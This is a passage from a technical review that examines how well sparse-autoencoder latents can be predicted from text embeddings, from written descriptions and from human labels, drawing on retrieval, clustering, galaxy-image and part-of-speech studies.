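Real embedding models process the whole text at once and don't simply average separate sentence vectors, so Gao and colleagues tested the relationship on a real model. They embedded 600 texts of ten sentences each, processing each text in one pass. Some texts used consecutive sentences, and others used sentences chosen at random across the collection. The rank correlation between C_pair and C_mean was 0.88, which shows that pooling pulls the vector away from individual sentences when a text is varied.

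Search experiments are consistent with this. *SitEmb-v1.5* (2025) reports that, for a fixed total length of returned text, a search finds less of the relevant material when each vector covers a longer passage.

But dilution doesn't necessarily destroy a signal. A cosine of 0.11 is small, but a classifier could still detect links if they shifted the vector in the same direction in every text. *Lost in a Single Vector* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested searches for a passkey or a single fact hidden in unrelated text. In documents of up to 4,000 tokens, one embedding model ranked the right document first in 100% of passkey searches and 89% of fact searches. Beyond 4,000 tokens, the figures fell to 30% and 23%. The Chatbot Arena responses that Jiang and colleagues used are all well under 4,000 tokens, a length at which this model still retained such details well.

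Lyu and colleagues also split the documents into chunks, embedded each chunk and combined the vectors. A form of max-pooling that takes the highest value in each position found every passkey in the long documents, while averaging the vectors found 90%. Averaging did better on the hidden facts, finding 74% compared with 45% for max-pooling, and on questions about long stories, where it scored 65 compared with 27. Both methods still found many more of the hidden passkeys and facts than embedding each long document in one pass, which suggests that the single pass had diluted them.

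Dilution seems too weak an explanation for texts as short as the Chatbot Arena responses, so the embedding model's training probably matters too. A passkey is the only thing that identifies its document, whereas the presence of a URL rarely helps match a text to a query. Earlier research on sentence embeddings raised the same possibility. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) tests sentence embeddings for surface information, such as which words a sentence contains, as well as for syntactic and semantic information. *SBERT-WK* (2020) runs similar tests on SBERT, an early and widely used sentence embedding model. It finds that SBERT does not capture word-level information and the inner structure of sentences well, and suggests that the cause is a training objective focused on the similarity of sentence pairs. Dilution across a long text can't explain that result, because the inputs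 are single sentences.

URLs are a good case for separating these explanations because a simple pattern match can find nearly all of them. One could train the same classifier to predict whether a text contains a URL, with no SAE involved. If it does well, the embedding has the information and the problem lies with the latent, which may fire on other things or miss some URLs, possibly because of absorption. A score that falls steadily as responses get longer would suggest that dilution is the main problem, but a poor score even on responses of one or two sentences would rule that out.

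### Mathematics, businesses and other cases that do not fit

A latent for mathematical expressions is in the bottom tenth for predictability, which is odd because it should be easy to tell from an embedding that a text is mathematical. The latent may be hard to predict because it covers only part of the subject. It fires in about 2% of responses, and mathematical expressions are probably more common than that in chatbot conversations.

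Suppose 10% of the responses contain mathematics, and the latent fires in a fifth of these and nowhere else. A classifier that identifies mathematics perfectly, but can't distinguish the mathematical responses where the latent fires from the rest, will have a precision of about 20% and a NAP of about 0.18. If another latent in the same bin fires in every text about some subject and in no others, a classifier that identifies that subject perfectly will have a NAP of 1. The scores would differ this much even if the embedding represented both subjects equally well.

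This would also explain the latent's 85% label score. Most texts where it doesn't fire are not mathematical, and the label is enough to rule those out. Predicting the latent from the embedding is harder because the classifier also has to distinguish the mathematical texts where it fires from those where it doesn't.

The unpredictable latents for colours in code and for software libraries may have the same problem. An embedding that makes code easy to recognise may not show which programs set a colour. If so, the predictable latent for "words that belong to code", which also fires in only about 2% of responses, would have to follow some recognisable kind of code, perhaps a single programming language. Its label score of 72.5% is the lowest among the predictable latents, which is consistent with the label being too broad.

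Businesses may instead be hard to predict because companies come up in answers about travel, software, law and cooking, often only in passing. The texts that mention them have little else in common, so the classifier can't rely on the subject. Musical artists are more likely to appear in texts about music.

It is harder to explain why the latent for contrasting ideas is predictable. Contrasts occur in texts on every subject, and there is no obvious reason why an embedding would capture them. But the latent fires in only about 2% of responses, so it must miss most contrasts. It might respond mainly to contrasts in one language, which would make it easy to predict for the same reason as German punctuation. Reading a few dozen of the texts where it fires would probably show whether it does.

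Conditional statements may be more common in certain kinds of response, such as advice ("if the pain continues, see a doctor") or answers to hypothetical questions, and an embedding could well capture that a text is giving advice. By contrast, phrases such as "for example" and "additionally" appear in almost any explanation, and the latent for them is at the bottom of the same bin.

That bin also contains two latents that seem to respond to the form of a word more than to a concept. One has a label combining "millions" and "military", which share little except their first three letters. The other is the latent for knowledge cut-off dates, whose label also mentions the frequency limit of a filter, so it may respond to the word "cutoff" in both senses. The first latent is among the most predictable, perhaps because armies and large sums of money both tend to come up in texts about history,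 politics or economics. The cut-off latent is among the least predictable, perhaps because a chatbot may mention its cut-off date in an answer on almost any subject. If so, a latent tied to the form of a word can still be easy to predict if the word tends to appear in texts on related subjects.

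## What retrieval and clustering show about properties that embeddings lose

If embeddings lose some property of a text, searching for texts with that property should work badly with embeddings and better with latents. Jiang and colleagues ran both kinds of search on the same texts, and also clustered the texts using each representation. These experiments are only an indirect test of what embeddings lose. Their advantage over ranking latents with a classifier is that they start from properties people care about and use a language model to judge whether each text has them.

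### The retrieval benchmark

This benchmark tests whether a system finds texts with a stated property, such as a tone or a format, whereas most search benchmarks test whether it finds the passage that answers a question. It uses six collections of 10,000 texts each: user prompts from Chatbot Arena, model responses from the same site, reasoning traces from the model DeepSeek-R1, documents from the Pile (a large mixed dataset for training language models), abstracts of biology papers, and short stories from Reddit. The researchers wrote 30 to 50 queries for each collection by hand. For example, one biology query describes abstracts that report negative results, and one story query describes stories that address the reader directly. A language model then labeled which texts match each query.

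To search with latents, the group embeds the query and finds the latents whose labels have the most similar embeddings. A language model discards the irrelevant ones and puts the rest in order of relevance. The score of a text d is then

score(d) = Σ wᵢ aᵢ(d)

where aᵢ(d) is the max-pooled activation of latent i and wᵢ is its weight. A setting called the temperature controls how far the weight spreads beyond the top latent. Very low temperatures did badly on every collection, which the group puts down to imprecise labels and to latents being narrower than the queries. An embedding model therefore has a role in this method too, but it only compares the query with the labels and never processes the texts.

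The strongest embedding method in the benchmark uses query expansion. A language model writes short phrases that might appear in a matching text, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large embeds each phrase. The method ranks the texts by cosine similarity to each phrase, then merges the rankings.

The table gives each method's mean average precision (MAP). This is the average precision used earlier, with relevant texts in place of firings, averaged over a collection's queries. MAP isn't adjusted for how common each property is, so comparisons are fair between methods within a row but not between rows.

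| Collection | Embedding with query expansion | Latents | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Model responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

Latents do better on three collections, about equally well on two and worse on user prompts. These gaps are small for so few queries. If the difference between the two methods has a standard deviation of 0.25 from query to query, its average over 40 queries has a standard error of 0.04, and most of the gaps in the table are not much larger than that. The result for reasoning traces is more convincing because the gap is the largest and is not due to a few large gains outweighing many losses. With the best settings for that collection, only one query's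 score fell by more than 0.1 when latents replaced the embedding.

The combined method merges the two rankings and has the highest MAP on five of the six collections. On the sixth, reasoning traces, it is slightly worse than latents alone. Merging two noisy rankings often helps even when both rely on the same information, so this gain doesn't prove that latents contribute something the embedding lacks. But Jiang and colleagues also compared how the methods order the relevant texts, and the latents' order differed most from the others. Latents and embeddings seem to find different texts, at least near the top of the list.

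### Which queries gain and which lose

Results vary much more between individual queries than the averages show. Jiang and colleagues list the three queries in each collection that gain most from latents and the three that lose most. The table shows some of these, with each method's average precision. These figures use the best settings for each collection, so they don't exactly match the averages above.

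| Collection | Property in the query | Embedding with query expansion | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | Switches or mixes languages | 0.235 | 0.810 |
| User prompts | Asks for a summary | 0.403 | 0.902 |
| User prompts | Includes emojis | 0.066 | 0.480 |
| User prompts | Asks for fiction | 0.719 | 0.110 |
| User prompts | Asks for a joke or other humour | 0.860 | 0.443 |
| Model responses | Is brief | 0.657 | 0.434 |
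| The Pile | Has a question-and-answer format | 0.513 | 0.945 |
| Short stories | Includes time travel | 0.386 | 0.721 |

Some of these results are to be expected if embeddings mainly record subject matter. Emojis, switches between languages and question-and-answer formats can occur with any subject, and searching with latents finds them far better than searching with embeddings. Requests for jokes and stories tend to use recognisable words, which should make them easier to find with embeddings.

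Others don't fit. Time travel is a subject, yet latents do much better on it. Brevity has nothing to do with subject matter, and the embedding does better. (Max-pooling may be partly to blame, because no single token makes a text short. The top latent for this query is also the wrong one, since its label describes instructions to be brief.)

The most instructive contrast is between requests for summaries, where the latents score 0.902, and requests for fiction, where they score 0.110. Both are ordinary instructions, and Llama must represent both to respond properly. The label of the top latent for summaries is nearly the same as the query, while the label of the top latent for fiction is about creative writing in general, which would also cover poems and slogans. The method therefore probably chose or weighted its latents badly for fiction, and the low score is very weak evidence that the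 dictionary has no information about such requests.

An embedding may likewise contain a property even if comparing it with the embeddings of example phrases by cosine similarity fails to detect it, because this is a crude way to extract a property from a vector.

### The "stuck in a loop" query

One query for model responses describes a response that repeats itself or seems stuck in a loop. Without query expansion, the embedding returns texts about similar subjects. The top result discusses a context memory that gets corrupted and makes a model lose track of the conversation, but the text does not repeat itself.

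With query expansion, a language model writes examples of repetitive text, such as "The sky is blue" several times in a row. The top result is "Grass is green," because the embedding captured the example's subject but not its repetition. The second result is a short list of words in which "apple" appears twice. Only the third, a numbered list with the letter "a" at every number, is really repetitive.

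The three highest-ranked latents all have labels about a model stuck in a repetitive loop. Their top results are a French passage that keeps repeating "de la peur", a recipe that repeatedly lists tomato, onion, garlic and cilantro, and a list that names the same album several times. These texts have no subject in common. Average precision rises from 0.129 with the expanded embedding query to 0.532 with latents.

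Llama probably represents repetition so clearly because recognizing it helps to predict the next token. Once a text has started to loop, the next word is usually the one that followed last time. Contrastive training does little to reward information about repetition, just as it does little to reward a count of semicolons.

Looping is the best example of a property that an embedding handles badly, but the vector may still contain some trace of it. Repetition should affect the tokens' vectors, since each is computed in context, and a classifier trained on a few hundred looping responses might detect the effect.

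### What else could explain the differences

The method selects latents by their labels, so label quality affects which ones it uses. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* mentions a latent that is labeled as being about black holes but fires on the word "black". A search for astronomy could select it and return texts about black cats. Jiang and colleagues wrote new labels using text from the Pile and from the chat data, without changing the latents, and retrieval improved on collections similar to those sources.

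In tests with SAEs on Google's Gemma models, larger models and larger dictionaries both improved retrieval, and dictionary size had the greater effect. A larger dictionary is more likely to include a latent that fits the query.

The wording of the queries may favour latents. Many queries begin with phrases such as "The user explicitly instructs the model", and many of Goodfire's labels use similar language ("The user is requesting text summarization"). A query in this style is easy to match to a label but doesn't resemble the prompts it is meant to find. Query expansion reduces this problem for embeddings, but the example phrases introduce subjects of their own, as the loop query shows.

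Jiang and colleagues also observe that latents work better on text that language models wrote or that resembles their writing, and note that the SAE was trained on chats. Similarity to the training data can't fully explain this pattern, because latents do worst relative to the embedding on user prompts, which are very close to that data. They also clearly outperform the embedding on short stories, which are much further from it.

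Text length might be a better explanation. Prompts are often a sentence or two, while reasoning traces and stories tend to be long, so the dilution that could make a URL hard to predict may also affect the longer texts' embeddings more. Splitting each collection by length and comparing the methods on the short and long halves would test this explanation without new searches.

### Clustering solutions to maths problems

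Clustering needs no query, so its results don't depend on how a query is worded. Jiang and colleagues divided 1,000 written solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, into three groups. With the dense embedding, the groups followed the content of the problems, which was time and distance, money, or counting objects. An embedding model instructed to focus on step-by-step reasoning style produced almost the same groups.

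For the latents, the group kept only the 500 with labels most similar to "step by step reasoning" and turned them into on/off values. They measured the similarity of two solutions by dividing the number of latents active in both by the number active in at least one. The resulting clusters reflect how the solutions are written. Solutions in one cluster are procedures with words like "first" and "then", those in another link their steps with "so" and "since", and those in the third go more directly to the calculations.

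To find out whether the embedding contains these groups as well, they measured how well each cluster holds together in embedding space. The measure is conductance, which for a cluster S is roughly

φ(S) = (total similarity between S and the other texts) / (total similarity between S and all texts)

A low value means that the texts in S are mainly similar to one another. Each cluster's z-score is the number of standard deviations between its value and the average for random sets of the same size.

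| Method | z-scores of its three clusters in embedding space | Share of texts a language model assigns to the same cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Dense embedding | −16.0, −45.9, −22.4 | 42%, 94%, 98% |
| Embedding with an instruction | −15.0, −40.1, −21.6 | 52%, 98%, 88% |
| Latents about reasoning | −2.4, −4.2, −4.3 | 75%, 55%, 73% |

For the last column, a language model assigned each solution to a cluster using only the cluster descriptions. It did better on the style clusters than guessing, which would be right about a third of the time, so these clusters are real, though less distinct than the best content clusters.

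Compared with the other clusters, the style clusters look nearly random in embedding space, but not completely. If the conductance of random sets follows a normal distribution, only about one set in 100 would reach −2.4, and far fewer than one in 10,000 would reach −4.2. The embedding therefore seems to contain at least a weak trace of the style, or of something correlated with it, such as a type of problem that people tend to solve in a certain way. The large scores for the dense embedding's own clusters are expected because the clustering method looked for groups that hold together in this space.

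A property that is easy to extract from an embedding can also have little effect on similarities. Suppose an embedding represents style along one direction, with a value of 0.1 for one style and −0.1 for the other, and represents content along all the other directions. The similarity of two solutions is then their similarity in content, plus 0.01 if the styles match or minus 0.01 if they don't. If similarity in content varies between 0.3 and 0.7, the 0.02 difference due to style will hardly affect the clusters. But a classifier that uses only the style direction would separate the two styles perfectly.

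This possibility limits what both the clustering and the retrieval benchmark can show, because both use the embedding through overall similarity, where strong properties outweigh weak ones. Latents also have an advantage in the clustering because the group could drop irrelevant ones by label, which a dense embedding doesn't allow. A better test would use the labels from the retrieval benchmark to train a classifier on the embeddings for each query and see whether it finds the emojis, loops and changes of language. If it does, the embedding has kept the property and only the search by similarity fails.

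Clustering two collections of tweets by either latents or embeddings failed to recover their human-labelled sentiment and emotion groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a dictionary with many more latents for sadness than for surprise may separate kinds of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise.

### Dictionaries trained on the embeddings themselves

Researchers can also train an SAE on text embeddings instead of a language model's activations for each token. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts. They used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a smaller model related to the one in the retrieval benchmark. Each input is the embedding of a whole abstract, so there are no tokens to pool over.

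This is an extreme case for predictability, because the embedding completely determines every latent. If the number of active latents weren't limited to K, each latent would activate whenever a weighted sum of the embedding's entries exceeded some threshold. A logistic regression with the same weights would then rank every text that activates the latent above every text that doesn't, and score a perfect 1. The limit makes the threshold vary a little from text to text, so a single linear classifier may make some mistakes, but a predictor that runs the whole encoder makes none.

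Latents learned from an embedding can't contain anything that the embedding has lost, but they can make what remains easier to find, so they are a useful guide to what embeddings keep. Most of O'Neill and colleagues' examples are scientific topics, but their dictionaries also have latents for humorous writing and for critiques of scientific theories. The humour latent fits well with the retrieval benchmark, where the embedding was much better than Llama's latents at finding requests for jokes.

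Movva and colleagues (2025) use a dictionary of this kind to find which properties of a text predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes their three steps: the SAE converts each embedding into latents, a statistical model selects the few that best predict the outcome, and a language model describes what those latents respond to. The concepts that Peng and colleagues list for headlines include economic inequality and cats, but also direct requests or demands. Those for speeches in Congress include the national debt, but also phrases that stress negation or absence, and people named Katie or Kathryn.

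If those labels are roughly right, embeddings can retain generic wording and even a first name, the two kinds of detail that Jiang and colleagues expected them to lose. Headlines are very short, so their details should be easier to keep, but this explanation is less convincing for speeches.

*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) applies the same approach to SimLM, an embedding model for search, but nobody seems to have published a dictionary for the embeddings of the Chatbot Arena responses. Training one would allow a direct comparison with Llama's latents on the same texts. If Llama's dictionary had latents for repetitive loops and the embedding's dictionary had none, that would suggest, but not prove, that the embedding had lost them, because a dictionary can miss what its input contains. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, found latents in their larger dictionaries with no close counterpart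 in the smaller ones, although both came from the same embeddings.

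## Predicting latents from written descriptions and from human labels

A language model that predicts a latent from its written description reads the text itself, so it isn't limited to the information in an embedding. Human labels are a narrower input because they cover only what someone thought worth labelling before anyone trained the SAE.

### From simulation to yes/no predictions

Researchers first used descriptions to predict the activations of single neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe what neurons in the older GPT-2 XL respond to. They tested each description by simulation, in which a language model reads the description and a passage, then predicts how strongly the neuron activates on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

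OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of the project that most of the descriptions scored poorly. The technique also worked less well on larger models. Even the high-scoring descriptions were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audits the descriptions of the top 0.6% of neurons, which GPT-4 itself rated as well explained. As predictions of where the neuron activates, these descriptions had a precision of 0.64, so more than a third of the predicted activations were wrong.

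Part of the reason may be how test passages are usually chosen. The tests mix random passages with the ones where the unit is most active, and a description can fit the strongest activations but be wrong about the rest. A wider sample would have been expensive. EleutherAI, the research group behind a cheaper method, estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million GPT-2 latents, compared with $1,300 for its own.

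The cheaper method, by Paulo and colleagues, replaces strengths with yes/no predictions. They argue that a latent is off almost everywhere, so most of its variation lies in whether it fires, not in how strongly. They propose several tests, of which two have become common:

- Detection, which Jiang and colleagues use to score their labels, only asks whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage.
- In fuzzing, the passage has some tokens highlighted, and the language model predicts whether these are the tokens on which the latent fires.

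A description that gives the right tokens but not the right contexts can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection. Suppose a latent fires on the word "bank" only in texts about rivers, and its description is just "the word 'bank'". The description helps the model identify correct highlighting in fuzzing, but in detection it also leads the model to predict firings in texts about money.

The score also depends on how the description was produced. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest activations tend to be specific but miss the weaker ones, while descriptions based on the full range can be too broad to be useful. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model specifically to write descriptions, so some latents that score badly today may score better with better descriptions.

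Some latents are probably easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Its detection score is 0.6, while guessing would score 0.5 on equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate it.

### Scoring a latent without describing it

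A low detection score could mean that the description is poor or that the latent itself is hard to interpret. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* separates the two with a test called intruder detection, which needs no description. The evaluator sees five short passages and has to pick out the one in which the latent doesn't fire. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

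The paper's two authors did this themselves for 105 latents from a small language model and were right 64% of the time on average. A third of the latents scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%, which is close to guessing. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the latents on the same task had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, so a language model can do most of this work.

People did better (78%) when the firing passages came from the strongest tenth of a latent's activations. In a variant of the test, the latent fires in all five passages, but at a different strength in one of them. Llama 3.1 70B found the odd passage 51% of the time when it was a weak one among strong ones, but did no better than chance when it was a strong one among weak ones. The first result suggests that not every latent is a simple switch for one concept, since there would then be no way to tell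 the odd passage from the others. One explanation is that strong firings share a narrow pattern and weak firings a looser one, which the strong passages also fit.

The ranking by embeddings uses on/off coding, which counts weak and strong firings equally. A latent that fires strongly only on texts about medicines may also fire weakly on texts about health in general. A description of the strong firings would then be accurate but miss many of the texts that Jiang and colleagues count as positive.

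### Replacing real activations with predicted ones

Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave descriptions a much harder test in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. If a description captures a latent, replacing the latent's true activations with those predicted from the description should leave the language model working as before.

Paulo and Belrose tried this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to predict the output of part of a layer from its input. Theirs has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active at a time. For each latent, Llama 3 8B used the description and the text so far to predict how strongly the latent activated at the last token, on a scale from zero to ten. They rescaled these predictions, kept the 32 largest, ran them through the transcoder's decoder and put the result back into Pythia.

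Pythia then predicted the next token about as well as it had 10–15% of the way through training. Setting the output of that part of the layer to zero did similar damage, so the descriptions contributed very little. Some of the damage came from the transcoder itself, since even with the true activations Pythia only did as well as it had about 25% of the way through training. An SAE at the same layer gave similar results.

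The main problem was false positives. Paulo and Belrose estimate that the predictions had a specificity of about 80%, meaning that 80% of inactive latents were correctly predicted to be inactive. That would be respectable in a detection test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, but here 32,736 latents are inactive on each token, so a 20% error rate produces about 6,500 false positives per token. The specificity would have to be 99.9% to reduce the false positives to 32, the number of latents that are actually active.

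The rescaling was meant to fix this by giving each latent's predictions the same distribution as its true activations, which sets most of the predictions to zero. That removed many false alarms, but also many correct predictions. Paulo and Belrose report that the rewritten model can do better than the zeroed one when the rescaling is more accurate. They expect more data to help, but 10,000 prompts already required 327 million predictions.

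The experiment is a harsh test because it used one-sentence descriptions and a fairly small model to apply them, and stronger models might do much better. It also gives some support to ranking latents by detection score. Descriptions with higher scores had fewer false alarms and fewer misses, so the scores rank the descriptions roughly correctly, although they overstate how good they all are.

### How descriptions carry over to other texts

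The descriptions that Goodfire supplies with its SAE are based on chat conversations, but Jiang and colleagues apply the SAE to many other kinds of text. In another appendix, they examine whether the descriptions also hold for those texts. They took 1,000 documents each from the Pile, biology abstracts and GPT-5's answers to Chatbot Arena prompts. For each collection, they chose 100 latents that fire in more than 10% of the documents. A language model then judged from each latent's description alone whether each document has the property it describes.

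They compared these judgements with the latent's actual firings using the F1 score:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of documents where the latent fires and the description applies, FP is the number where only the latent fires, and FN is the number where only the description applies. Jiang and colleagues treat the latent's firings as predictions of the judgements of whether the description applies, which is the reverse of detection. But swapping the two doesn't change F1, so it also measures how well the description predicts the latent.

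F1 over all documents is a stricter measure than accuracy on a balanced test because it counts every false alarm. The broad label that scored 90% on the balanced test matched every text where its latent fired and 20% of the others. Its F1 would be 0.53 if the latent fired in 10% of the documents, and 0.17 if it fired in 2%.

With Goodfire's original descriptions, the spread of F1 scores was similar in all three collections. Jiang and colleagues conclude that latents are fairly robust to a change of domain. They repeated the test with an SAE of the same size on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The scores were also stable there, but more spread out.

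They also wrote new descriptions for each collection, based on ten documents where the latent fires and ten where it doesn't. With these descriptions, the larger model had a clearly higher median F1 on the GPT-5 answers, which resemble the SAE's training data, but no real advantage on the Pile or the biology abstracts. They suggest that improving F1 will take more fundamental changes to SAEs than training them on a bigger model.

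The appendix shows the scores only in plots, and the conclusion about robustness applies to the latents as a group, not to each description. Jiang and colleagues drew the latents separately for each collection, so the three samples probably share few latents. A latent that hardly ever fires on biology abstracts couldn't be in the biology sample, so the study can't show whether its description would still be accurate for those abstracts. Following the same latents across all three collections would be a better test, though it would need many more documents to include latents that rarely fire.

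### Why the URL latent ranks high from its description

Latents rank differently by description than by embedding. The clearest example is the URL latent, which scores 97.5% from its description but is in the bottom tenth of its bin for embeddings. The latent for drugs and medications, in the same bin, scores only 75% from its description but is in the top tenth for embeddings. If each score comes from 40 texts, which seems likely from the printed values, the two latents had 39 and 30 correct predictions. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, although this pair is an extreme one picked from a table.

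The obvious reason for the difference is that the language model has the text, where a URL is easy to spot. However, the classifier on embeddings trains on 8,000 responses, so it can learn where the latent actually fires, while the language model has only a one-sentence description of the latent to go on. For example, the description of the drugs latent covers the names of medicines, their development and their effects, but leaves unclear whether a text about vitamins should count. A trained classifier can learn this from the examples.

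*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* gives better evidence of how closely the rankings agree overall than two latents can. Its second method, example embedding scoring, uses an embedding model to check whether a new passage lies closer to others of its own kind (firing or non-firing) than to the other kind. With an ordinary embedding model, these scores had a correlation of 0.60 with detection scores across 112 latents, so one score accounts for only about 36% of the variation in the other.

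That is evidence that the two rankings are loosely related, and the relationship may be even weaker for whole responses. The passages compared were only 32 tokens long, so a URL would make up much of the passage and probably affect its embedding a lot. Like the retrieval benchmark, the method relies on cosine similarity, which can miss information that the embedding contains. The small check by Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in description scores between the two ends of their ranking, which is also consistent with a weak relationship.

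After the researchers fine-tuned the embedding model on firings of other latents, its correlation with human intruder detection rose from 0.42 to 0.78. They suspect that the original model could not interpret the marks that highlight the active tokens. The embedding model's training can therefore greatly affect how predictable a latent is from embeddings.

### Galaxy images and the labels of volunteers

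*Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology* (Wu and Walmsley, 2025) compared latents with human labels for images from the Euclid space telescope. The labels come from Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers answer a series of questions about each image, starting with whether the galaxy is smooth or has visible features. Each of the 46 labels is a vote fraction, the share of volunteers who gave a particular answer.

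The SAEs were trained on the embeddings of two image networks. One, Zoobot, is a supervised network that learned from volunteers' answers. The other is self-supervised and learned without labels, by filling in the hidden 90% of each image.

To measure how predictable a latent is from the labels, Wu and Walmsley fit a linear regression that predicts its strength from all the vote fractions:

â = c + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + β₄₆v₄₆

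Here v₁ to v₄₆ are the vote fractions for an image, and the regression learns c and the weights β. The score is

R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²

where a is the latent's true strength on an image, ā is its average strength and the sums run over the images. R² is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always predicting the average. Wu and Walmsley suggest that a latent with a low R² may be novel, but add that it may instead respond to several unrelated things.

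They show R² only in plots, but they give numbers for a simpler measure. They find each latent's strongest rank correlation with any label, regardless of sign, and average the result over many latents. For comparison, they computed the same measure for principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most.

| Features | Supervised network | Self-supervised network |
|---|---|---|
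| First 5 principal components | 0.618 | 0.455 |
| 5 most frequently active latents | 0.402 | 0.589 |
| First 64 principal components | 0.176 | 0.434 |
| 64 most frequently active latents | 0.296 | 0.523 |

All of these are far above chance, which Wu and Walmsley put at 0.041 for the supervised network and 0.0072 for the other. (These values seem to use base-10 logarithms in a formula that calls for natural ones. With natural logarithms it gives about 0.06 and 0.01, which changes nothing important.)

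In the supervised network, the first few principal components match the labels better than the latents do. This is expected because the network learned from such labels, so its embeddings should vary most along the distinctions between them. The first component, for example, separates smooth galaxies from the rest. Later components match the labels much less well, and across 64 features the latents match them better.

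The self-supervised network has higher correlations over 64 features even though it never saw a label. Most of the strongest matches are with labels for faulty images, such as those with overexposed stars or ghosts (stray reflections inside the telescope), so the higher correlations don't mean that it has learned more about galaxies. Wu and Walmsley suspect that the network represents these flaws so prominently because they cover many pixels and it has to reconstruct them.

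Some latents follow patterns that the Galaxy Zoo questions don't cover. In the supervised network, these patterns include dust lanes, dark bands across galaxies seen edge-on, and elliptical galaxies with bluer companions. Such latents support treating a low R² as a sign of novelty. But most of the supervised network's principal components also have a low R², and Wu and Walmsley could not identify what the components represent after about the 30th. A low R² is therefore equally consistent with a feature that nobody can interpret.

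### Parts of speech

Grammar is another field where people have labelled nearly everything. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3 8B on an English corpus of about 250,000 tokens, each tagged with one of 17 parts of speech. They recorded which of an SAE's 131,072 latents fire on each token. They mainly predicted tags from latents, but their results also indicate how well a tag could predict a latent.

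The researchers trained a classifier for each tag and ranked the latents by their weight in it. They then counted how many of the top latents were needed for 95% of the tokens with that tag to activate at least one. The resulting 17 groups, one per tag, average more than 30 latents each and together contain 498 different latents. A classifier restricted to these 498 was about as good as one that used all the latents. When the researchers replaced them with random latents, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.24.

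The SAE contains plenty of information about nouns, but apparently no single latent for them. Jiang and colleagues expected a noun latent to be hard to predict from an embedding. Their SAE comes from a different model and layer, but it may not have a noun latent either.

If a tag is spread over many latents, it will predict each of them badly. Suppose that nouns make up 20% of tokens and that a latent fires on 2% of tokens, all of them nouns. Knowing that a token is a noun raises the probability that the latent fires from 2% to 10%, but the tag predicts the latent with an R² of only 0.08. The R² is low because the latent follows a finer distinction than the tag does, not because the latent is novel or noisy. Similarly, a latent that covers only part of mathematics is hard to predict from an embedding.

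The groups also overlap. In short test sentences such as "There is a dog", the groups detected 94% of the tags that were present, but only 19% of their detections were correct. Some errors have linguistic causes, such as "drink" being either a noun or a verb. Others come from latents that respond to the first token of a sentence, whatever its part of speech.

It is also unclear how much of this reflects grammar rather than word identity. Tags that cover few words, such as determiner, need fewer latents, and Bondielli and colleagues point out that latents for individual words could be enough to cover them. They still conclude that word identity plays a minor role, because accuracy dropped from 0.88 to 0.54 when they gave each word a random tag. But a classifier on the model's input embeddings, which contain only the identity of the token, also reached 0.88, so knowing the word is enough to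 match the accuracy of the latents. Accuracy may have dropped with random tags because similar words no longer shared a tag.

### Telling a new concept from a missing label or noise

If human labels don't predict a latent, the latent may follow a concept that nobody has described before, a familiar concept that the labelling scheme left out, or nothing coherent. A linear regression can miss a combination of labels that does predict the latent, so it is worth checking for one before choosing between these explanations.

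Suppose two independent labels each apply to 20% of galaxies, and a latent fires exactly when both apply. The labels then determine the latent completely, but a linear regression on them reaches an R² of only 0.33. A decision tree would predict the latent perfectly because it can represent "both apply". Finer distinctions within a label, like those in the parts-of-speech study, are harder to rule out, and doing so may require more detailed labels.

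If a more flexible predictor also fails, intruder detection can show whether the latent's firings have anything in common. It works better here than a description score because a new concept may be easy to recognise before anyone can describe it. The examples should come from the full range of firing strengths, since a latent's strongest firings tend to look more coherent than the rest. In 20 trials, someone guessing will get four right on average and eight or more only about 3% of the time. A threshold of eight is good enough for testing one latent, but about 30 out of 1,000 pure-noise latents would pass it, so a search through a whole dictionary needs more trials or a second round for those that pass.

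A latent can fail the test without being noise. The latent for reputation would probably fail, because its common element is in the model's output, not in the passages that activate it. A pattern that spans more than 32 tokens could also be invisible in passages of that length.

For a latent that passes, the next step is to create the label that may be missing. Someone writes down what the examples where the latent fires seem to share, and annotators who don't know where it fires look for that feature in new examples. A large rise in R² when their answers are added to the regression with the original labels would confirm that the original scheme lacked a concept the latent follows. Finding out whether the concept is also new to science takes a specialist and a literature search. Astronomers have long known about dust lanes, so the dust-lane latent reveals only a gap in the Galaxy Zoo questions.

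Image faults are a harder case. Wu and Walmsley could tell what many latents of the self-supervised network were following because Galaxy Zoo has labels for these faults. Without those labels, a latent for ghosts would have had a low R², people would have passed it in intruder detection, and annotators would have agreed on where the pattern appears. It would have looked like a new type of galaxy until someone compared the images with another telescope's images of the same galaxies.

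## Predicting latents from another model and from another training run

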